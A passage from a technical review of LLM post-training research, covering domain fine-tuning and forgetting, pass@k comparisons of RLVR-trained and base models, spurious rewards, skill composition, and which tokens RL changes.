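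Later medical models have done better on such tests, but it is not clear how much of the gain comes from medical knowledge. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, studied two versions of a model called Aloe and another model called MediPhi. They report that fine-tuning generally improved medical scores while changing only a small part of how the models represent text. When they subtracted the direction of the weight change due to fine-tuning, the average score of the Aloe model built on Llama 3 fell from 72.4% to 25.3%, about what guessing would give on four-choice questions. The average fell from 80.2% to 74.4% for the Aloe model built on Qwen2.5, and from 79.3% to 78.9% for MediPhi.

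The two Aloe models started from base models, so their fine-tuning also had to teach them to follow instructions. The Llama version's drop to chance suggests that it lost that ability. The subtraction made almost no difference for MediPhi, which started from an instruction-tuned model. A fair test of medical training has to compare a medical model with a general model that has had similar instruction tuning.

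*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with Meta's general instruction-tuned version. In one task, the models chose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other task, the models decided whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon that a layperson would not understand. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

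Of the 368 words that UltraMedical got wrong and the general model got right on the second task, 367 were ordinary words that UltraMedical called jargon. It was also more overconfident on both tasks, as its high-confidence answers were less accurate than the general model's. Largely the same components carried information about jargon in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to those that favoured the answer "jargon". Reducing that weight closed the gap with the general model. This suggests that the medical training biased the model towards answering "jargon", much as fine-tuning on abstracts biases a model towards predicting abstracts, without removing the knowledge it already had. The study covers only one medical model, so it doesn't show that medical fine-tuning usually has this effect.

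### Fine-tuning for German law

A study of German law had much better results. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the text of German statutes. They compared two ways of generating this data. In the simple method, they asked the model for a few questions about each section of a law. In the more elaborate method, they asked for questions at four levels of difficulty, from what a section says to cases that require combining several sections, and used a second model to remove answers that the statute did not support. For the section on inheriting possession, the simple method produced a question about which section covers the subject. The elaborate method also produced a question about whether an heir already possesses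 the valuables in a locked flat when an acquaintance removes them.

| Model and training data | Civil code, open questions | Civil code, multiple choice | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 39.2% | 64.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple questions | 37.6% | 64.2% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded questions | 59.2% | 68.2% | 67.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, before fine-tuning | 36.8% | 67.0% | 71.6% |
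| Gemma 3 12B, simple questions | 46.6% | 67.1% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, graded questions | 76.4% | 75.1% | 71.0% |

On two further tests, which used legal documents from the web, the graded questions raised scores by 4 to 16 points. The simple questions lowered Llama's score on one of these tests from 43.0% to 35.4%. No general score changed by more than about 3 points.

The test questions came from sections of the law that did not appear in the training data, so the models can't have answered them by memorising those sections in fine-tuning. They must have become better at using what they already knew or at reading a legal text. The gains on open questions, which GPT-4.1 marked, were also several times larger than those on multiple choice, so some of the improvement may come from how the models present a legal answer, for example by citing the right law. The study is good evidence that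 fine-tuning can produce a more useful legal model with little loss of general ability, but much weaker evidence that it can teach a model new law. The graded questions also went through a filter that the simple ones did not, so difficulty alone may not explain the better result.

### When specialising costs general ability

Other researchers have found large losses in general ability. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points across the models it compares, with losses in following instructions and in understanding other languages. Such losses can also spoil answers within the specialist field. For example, a model may solve a maths problem correctly but ignore the user's instruction to write only in lowercase letters. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*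 (2026) compared several methods on two 3B models, with medical calculations as one of the tasks, and found that ordinary SFT gave the best specialist scores but caused severe losses elsewhere.

Much of the difference between these results and the German study may come from the training settings. Lin, Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) showed in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can prevent much of the loss of general ability while giving similar results in the specialist field. They also tested LoRA adapters, averaging model weights, and their own method, which changes how much each token counts in the training loss. Their method gave the best balance between specialist and general performance, but none of the methods removed the trade-off completely.

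Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured how much a developer gives up by training more gently. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools and tested nine general abilities, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Compared with the run that scored highest on tool use, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and 9.27 points higher on the general tests. A developer who looked only at the tool-use test would have chosen the run that lost much more general ability.

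Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the settings with the highest sum of specialist and general accuracy, or setting a limit on the loss of general accuracy and choosing the settings with the best specialist accuracy within it. Their other specialist tasks were chemistry questions and the American bar exam. They also reran an experiment from earlier work in which Llama 3.1 8B had forgotten a great deal while learning to answer general-knowledge questions. With different settings, the model learned more than in the original experiment and forgot essentially nothing. Earlier researchers had blamed such forgetting on SFT itself and recommended reinforcement learning. The section on the steps of reasoning compares the two methods.

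A smaller learning rate isn't always safer. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long worked solutions for one pass over the data. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and to 40.5% at 1 × 10⁻⁵. The run at the lower rate had also learned less mathematics. A second pass brought most of the gain in mathematics but left IFEval at 41.6%, so stopping too early probably doesn't explain the low score. The only way to know whether a particular learning rate has preserved general ability is to test for it.

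Fine-tuning also disturbs more of a model's earlier abilities when the model starts far from the specialist text, because it then needs stronger training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests reducing this distance by mixing some of the specialist data into pretraining. Adding 2% specialist data had almost no effect on how well the model predicted general text. When later fine-tuned on the specialist data, the model needed less adaptation, forgot less, and in most cases scored several points higher on questions about music, chemistry and mathematics than a model that first saw the data in fine-tuning. Only organisations that pretrain their own models can use this method.

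## Reasoning ability counted over many attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can more than double a model's accuracy on mathematics problems. The trained model might be solving problems that the starting model could never solve, or it might be solving at the first attempt problems that the starting model solved once in fifty attempts. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have both models attempt each problem many times.

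### Pass@k

A model's pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The score on a test is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model's score stays at 60% however many attempts it gets. The share of problems the base model solves at least once rises to 18% after 10 attempts, first overtakes the trained model at 46 attempts with 60.5%, and reaches 99% at 256. Training has made the model thirty times as accurate on a single attempt, but it has also left the model unable to solve 40% of the problems. The base model's lead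 is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among 46 attempts, for example with a test suite or a proof checker.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n attempts per problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. Each group of k is a fair trial of k attempts, so the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula instead gives 67%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. When n equals k, there is only one group, so each problem counts as either solved or unsolved.

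### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used models that other teams had trained with RLVR directly from Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, they used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that had already had some fine-tuning before RLVR. Each model got the same prompt as the one it was compared with, without solved examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

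With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models, but the base models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those 20.

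Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows the model's scores on problems outside the training set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
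| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Single-attempt accuracy more than doubled, but pass@256 fell slightly. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which problems it can solve. Distillation raised accuracy at every number of attempts (see the next section).

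Their data give stronger support to the claim that the curves converge than to the claim that the trained model ends up behind. They tried six RL algorithms for 150 steps, and all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. The model trained with Reinforce++ also scored about half a point above the base model on both sets of Omni-MATH problems. Half a point is about four problems in the test set, and the estimate is noisiest at the right-hand end of each curve, where n equals k. The fall over 450 steps is larger, but it comes from one model and one algorithm.

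### Lucky guesses and decoding

With enough attempts, a model can guess a short answer correctly. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model had valid solutions to five of the remaining hard problems, and the trained model to four.

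It is not always easy to judge whether a solution is valid. One of the base model's AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later gives 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, so the answer isn't a pure guess, but getting it right took luck. The programming results are more convincing because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a guess, and the curves for those results had the same shape.

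Pass@k also depends on decoding, the rule for choosing tokens from a model's probabilities. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95%. Suppose a solution depends on a token with probability 0.01, and the only alternative has probability 0.99. The temperature lowers 0.01 to about 0.0005, and top-p then removes the token.

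RLVR usually concentrates a model's probabilities on fewer answers, so a trained model can lose more variety under these sampling settings than its base model does. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better but still fell short of the base model. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also improved their trained models' scores at large k by raising the temperature or top-p. They advise treating pass@k as an informative but incomplete measure of what a model can solve.

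### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Much of this research uses Qwen models, which respond unusually to RLVR. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random and other uninformative rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Shao and colleagues trace the gain to a detail of GRPO. To keep training stable, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability in the direction the reward favours once it has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A token with probability 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so it never restricts an increase. Over many random updates, this asymmetry strengthens the model's existing tendencies.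 Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect rewards in RLVR, lists two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. The other explanation is that the GRPO effect is too small to matter and that any strong enough model can benefit. Consistent with this, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, although that model almost never reasons in code. The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, models and GRPO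 settings.

Part of the gain may only make up for a poor starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowers the accuracy of Qwen base models, so experiments that use the template probably underestimate these models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone claiming better reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the base model when the base model is given a few solved examples in its prompt.

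*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model can already do. In one experiment, an OLMo 2 model was trained on strings of random tokens. Its final accuracy in mathematics depended strongly on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The reward contained no information in either case, so the instruction must have prompted useful behaviour that training then strengthened.

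A rise in pass@1 on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence of new reasoning, as Yue and colleagues maintain. But a base model that has memorised part of a test will also have a high pass@256 on that test, leaving RLVR little room to improve it. The pattern can't be entirely due to peculiarities of Qwen, because the pass@k curves of the base and RLVR models also crossed for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Longer training and less familiar tasks

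Yue and colleagues' runs lasted a few hundred steps, which may be too few. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that training often stalls at about that point because the KL penalty comes to outweigh the reward. A 2025 method called ProRL periodically replaces the starting model in that penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained. According to Cheng, Hao and colleagues, the ProRL study found reasoning strategies that the base model didn't reach even with extensive sampling, especially in areas where the base model was weak.

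*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, used the same kind of resets on a distilled 1.5B model over about 16,000 GPU-hours. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. These are single-attempt averages, so they don't test the ProRL study's claim. Some of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model repeatedly put its answers in the wrong kind of marker. On the harder types of puzzle, the trained model often made no real progress, which the report attributes to missing skills or background knowledge.

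Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on 92,000 problems from six areas, going beyond mathematics and programming to include logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables. On AIME, the trained 7B model led its base model until their scores crossed at 64 attempts, much as in Yue and colleagues' study. The trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model over the whole range. Both trained models also stayed ahead of their base models on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet.

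The team suggests that pretraining covers such puzzles much less than mathematics. As further evidence, mathematics, programming and science improved even when the RL data came from other areas, while logic, program simulation and tables improved substantially only with training on those areas. Answer format may still explain part of the puzzle result. Other Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes, trained with RL mainly on mathematics or science, scored about 1% or less on zebra puzzles even though the scoring gives partial credit, which suggests that the grading program couldn't read their answers.

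### Learning to combine known skills

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about pretraining by inventing the task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made up functions that transform strings, for example by reversing or repeating them, and gave the functions uninformative names such as func_16. They first taught a model what each function does. Then they used RL to train it on nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)), without showing it the definitions again.

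The model learned to work out combinations it had never seen, including combinations of more than two functions. The skill also transferred to the game Countdown if the model already had the basic skills for it. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Neither next-token training on the same data nor RL on single functions produced these abilities. Yuan and colleagues report that after RL on single functions, the model handled those functions very well but couldn't combine them.

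These experiments also suggest why other studies had found no gain at large k. A separate summary of the work, also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), gives the results by difficulty. As the number of attempts grew, the starting model caught up on single functions and to some extent on pairs, but the trained model kept a large lead on problems with three or more functions. A test can't show this kind of improvement if it consists mostly of problems that the starting model already solves within 256 attempts.

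Several other studies found that RL teaches models to combine skills:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. RL-trained models solved games with more numbers than in training, and used tree shapes they hadn't met in it. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones.
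- Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, asked a 1.5B model questions that combine memorised facts about invented people with new facts in the prompt. SFT on such questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar chains of relations but 18% on chains with an unfamiliar relation. RL on the same questions helped a great deal if the model had first learned recall and reading separately. It added almost nothing after SFT on the combined questions.
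- *Composition-RL* (2026) chained ordinary problems together so that the answer to one is needed for the next. Training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4B model and from 58% to 78% for a 30B model, compared with RL on the separate problems.

Other results are less favourable. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill trained separately. The models often exceeded 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

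*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees with Yuan and colleagues more directly. It found that RL extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if SFT had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL on the longer problems brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. Ma and Anand go further in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. On program-writing tasks, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, they found that RL preserved but never deepened the ability to combine operations that SFT had taught.

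### How much pretraining covers

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the pretraining as well. They generated word problems that get harder with the number of arithmetic operations, and pretrained 100-million-parameter models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted an answer as correct only if every step matched the known solution.

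On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever data it used. On longer problems, RL reliably raised pass@128 when its training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model failed most of these but solved some within 128 attempts. Zhang and colleagues call this range the "edge of competence". Training on these problems also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not give the same benefit.

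RL also needed only a little pretraining data from a new setting to transfer the skill there, such as from problems about a zoo to problems about a school. When at most 0.1% of the pretraining data used the new setting, the transfer failed. With 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The team also tested mid-training, an intermediate stage of next-token training on narrower data near the edge of the model's competence. For the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

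On this account, Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues tested tasks that pretraining covers to different degrees. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining covers heavily, so base models already solve most of them given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues used invented string functions, which pretraining hardly covers, so there is room for RL to add reasoning ability.

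### Three regimes

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, turns this reconciliation into two measurements that a developer can make before training: how often the starting model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when told which one to do. Together, these measurements define three regimes.

In the amplification regime, the model has the component skills and sometimes produces full solutions. RL makes those solutions more frequent, which raises pass@1 a lot but pass@k at large k only a little. In the composition-limited regime, the model has the component skills but almost never combines them into a full solution. If it solves a few problems during RL, both scores can rise. Otherwise, the developer has to supply worked combinations, easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps. In the acquisition-limited regime,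 the model lacks the component skills and needs mid-training, SFT or distillation before RL.

Qu tested the idea on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. The table shows each model's pass@64 before and after the same RL training.

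| Training before RL | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

Models that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly, yet two of the three gained nothing from RL. The third, Gemma, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL began, which was apparently enough for RL to build on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes RLVR's limits to problems with no correct attempt. Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* may disagree for the same reason,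 if one team's starting model occasionally produced a full solution and the other's never did.

The second measurement worked less well. Models trained on G only within mixed sequences scored almost zero when tested on G alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions and improved under RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that testing component skills predicts anything that the rate of full solutions doesn't. Real mathematics problems also don't divide into two known operations.

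### Zero probability and very small probability

The claim that RLVR can't exceed its base model has two readings. On the strict reading, RLVR can't produce an answer that the base model gives a probability of exactly zero, because the reweighting formula from the first section can't raise a zero. But language models give almost no answer a probability of zero, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical analysis, assumes that the base model can produce every possible text. With unlimited attempts, such a model would solve every problem that has a written solution, as would a program typing random tokens. No training could make a model exceed that, so the strict claim would hold whatever RL did. Sampling settings such as top-p do create exact zeros, but a tester can turn them off.

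The claim is useful when it refers to a fixed number of attempts. If a model fails at a problem 1,024 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 3/1,024, or 0.3%. The test can't distinguish a chance of 0.1% from one in a trillion, and that difference matters a great deal for training.

Yue and colleagues used perplexity to test whether the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had no higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own more typical solutions. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the base model could already produce such reasoning. But an average over a long text can hide a single decisive step. If the probability of one token in a 1,000-token solution falls from 0.8 to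 0.001, the solution becomes 800 times less likely, but its perplexity rises by less than 1%. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show that the base model would produce the key step in any practical number of attempts.

With a fixed number of attempts per problem, models trained with RL have outperformed their starting models in several controlled experiments. Qu's Gemma model, trained separately on F and G, failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems before RL, so its average success rate was probably no more than 0.03%. After RL, it succeeded in 48% of attempts. At a success rate of 0.03%, the earlier model would need over 2,000 attempts per problem to solve half the problems. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, where the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data, the model trained with RL solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved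 even with far more attempts.

RL can do this without ever sampling a solution to the test problem, because success on other problems changes weights the model also uses on the test problem. The starting model still matters because some attempts have to succeed during training, but it is less clear how much it limits what the model can eventually learn through RL.

### The limits of small models

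Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most about 32 billion parameters, and the most tightly controlled experiments used models with 2 billion or fewer. The training runs were also short. Cheng, Hao and colleagues used 160 GPUs for about three days per model, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours. That is less than a tenth of what DeepSeek used for RL on R1, and developers have since given post-training a much larger share of their compute. In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' AIME results, only the smaller model fell behind its base model, which suggests that the crossing seen in 7B models may not hold at larger sizes. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with more RL would eventually overtake its base model.

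Frontier systems of 2026 have proved major open theorems after far more RL than any model in these studies received. No pretraining text contained those proofs, so the systems can do much more than repeat solutions they have read. But the proofs don't show how much of that ability came from RL, because a new proof can be built from familiar steps, and the systems may have learned many of those steps during pretraining, mid-training and distillation. Measuring RL's contribution would require pass@k curves for the same system before and after RL, which outside researchers can't produce without access to the base models.

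## Which steps of the reasoning training changes

Accuracy measures how much RL improves a model, but not which parts of its answers produce the improvement. To identify those parts, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, changed individual tokens while a base model was writing. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, without prior SFT. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model also usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", wrote answers twice as long, and used "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3. Any of these changes might cause the gain or merely accompany it.

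### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Zhang and colleagues ran both models on the same growing text. At each position, they compared the models' first choices, meaning the tokens with the highest probability. If the first choices matched, the program drew the next token from the base model's probabilities as usual. If they differed, it used the trained model's first choice. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%. The share of RL's gain that this recovers is

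(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5%

The 95% confidence interval is 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 86.5% to 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

The intervention is larger than the 4% figure suggests. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model alone and 6,504 for the trained model. At 4%, each combined answer contained about 250 tokens from the trained model. The base model continued from every one of them, so a few early changes can redirect the rest of the answer.

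*Sparse but Critical* describes experiments that swapped tokens in both directions between Qwen2.5-32B and its RL-trained versions. Replacing about 38 tokens in each of the base model's answers with tokens from the version that training had changed least raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's own level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of that trained model's answers lowered accuracy to 8% again. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token. Matching a stronger version, which had an accuracy of about 45%, took about 280 swaps per answer. Where the models' probabilities differed clearly, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time, so RL mostly promoted tokens that already ranked near the top.

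Few of the borrowed tokens look like reasoning. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct combined answers to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% of the 9,099 replacements were ordinary wording changes, and only about 2% were opening or pause words. Some of the pause words had an obvious use. In one answer, a borrowed "Wait" immediately followed the sum 404 + 405 = 809 and led into a check for double counting. Many of the wording changes may not affect the result, but the experiment doesn't show which ones do.

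Inserting pause words by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy. Accuracy fell to 4.5% when the program forced the model to write "Wait" instead of any section header that followed a formula, and to 6.3% when it forced "Wait" wherever that was among the five most probable tokens. The trained model also writes "Wait" often, so its advantage must come partly from where it places the word.

The combined system also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. It solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. RL therefore seems to remove more variety than the gain in accuracy requires. Both models have to run at every token, so the method is a research tool and not a practical way to generate answers.

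### The opening word

All 1,920 combined answers began with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues forced only that word and let the base model write the rest, accuracy rose to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of RL's gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. The 35% is a rough figure because forcing "Alright, I", which is how the trained model usually continues, gave only 11.6%, or 17% of the gain, and the base model's accuracy varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

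*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from the opening of an answer. Starting Olmo-3-7B's answers with two fixed tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay", raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, also about the level of an RL-trained version. The researchers chose these openings without using any correct answers. They tested 20 openings that the model was likely to write and kept the one that produced the most agreement among its repeated answers to the same problem.

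RL had made the same openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Some other openings produced answers twice as long but scored lower than the model did with no fixed opening, so longer answers don't explain the improvement. The opening also brought Qwen3-14B to its RL version's level on AIME 2024, so harder problems alone don't fully explain the difference from the 35% result. Wang and colleagues used larger models and allowed almost four times as many tokens per answer. They also trained their Qwen model on the easier MATH problems, which may have left less for RL to add after the opening.

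To find out why "Okay" works, they looked at Olmo's mid-training data, where it opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the mid-training. When forced to open with "Chicken", the new model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, while a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4%. In one case, the model trained on the unedited data made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead of solving the one it was given.

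This result qualifies the claim that RL only elicits what a base model can already do. Olmo's base model had seen many worked examples of long reasoning before RL began, so part of what RL elicits may come from earlier training that resembles distillation. Those examples aren't the whole explanation, because the "Okay" opening already helped somewhat before mid-training.

### Sharpening the base model's probabilities

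If RL only makes a model's likeliest answers likelier, a different sampling method should produce the same gain without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling, which draws each whole answer y with probability proportional to

p₀(y)ᵅ, with α greater than 1

This is also the optimum of KL-penalised training when the reward for an answer is log p₀(y), with α = 1 + 1/β. That reward depends only on how probable the answer is, not on whether it is correct.

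Power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which has a single continuation, or with B, which has three. The answer beginning with A has probability 0.4, and the three beginning with B have 0.2 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is more likely. The equivalent low temperature squares the total probability of each first token, which gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so B is more likely. Power sampling thus accounts for what can follow each token, but doing it exactly would require adding up the weights of all possible answers, which is infeasible. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting an answer from a random position onward and accepting or rejecting each new version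 according to its probability. They report results close to GRPO's on MATH-500.

Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect from power sampling. On MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of RL's gain for their three models. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems with power sampling and 10.0% with ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8% with power sampling, about the same as when always choosing the most probable token. The method has trouble with long answers, since the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12% to 22%. It might have done better with a limit above 8,192 tokens.

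A more basic obstacle is that sharpening can make the base model fail more often on problems it usually gets wrong, whereas RL uses a reward that favours the right answer. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) relates the effect of sharpening to whether correct answers have higher log-probability than wrong ones. If a right answer has probability 0.1 and a wrong one 0.3, sharpening with α = 4 changes the ratio between them from 1:3 to 1:81. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that faithful power sampling helps only when the base model already suits the task, and that drawing several answers and keeping the one with the best score often worked as well or better.

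### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

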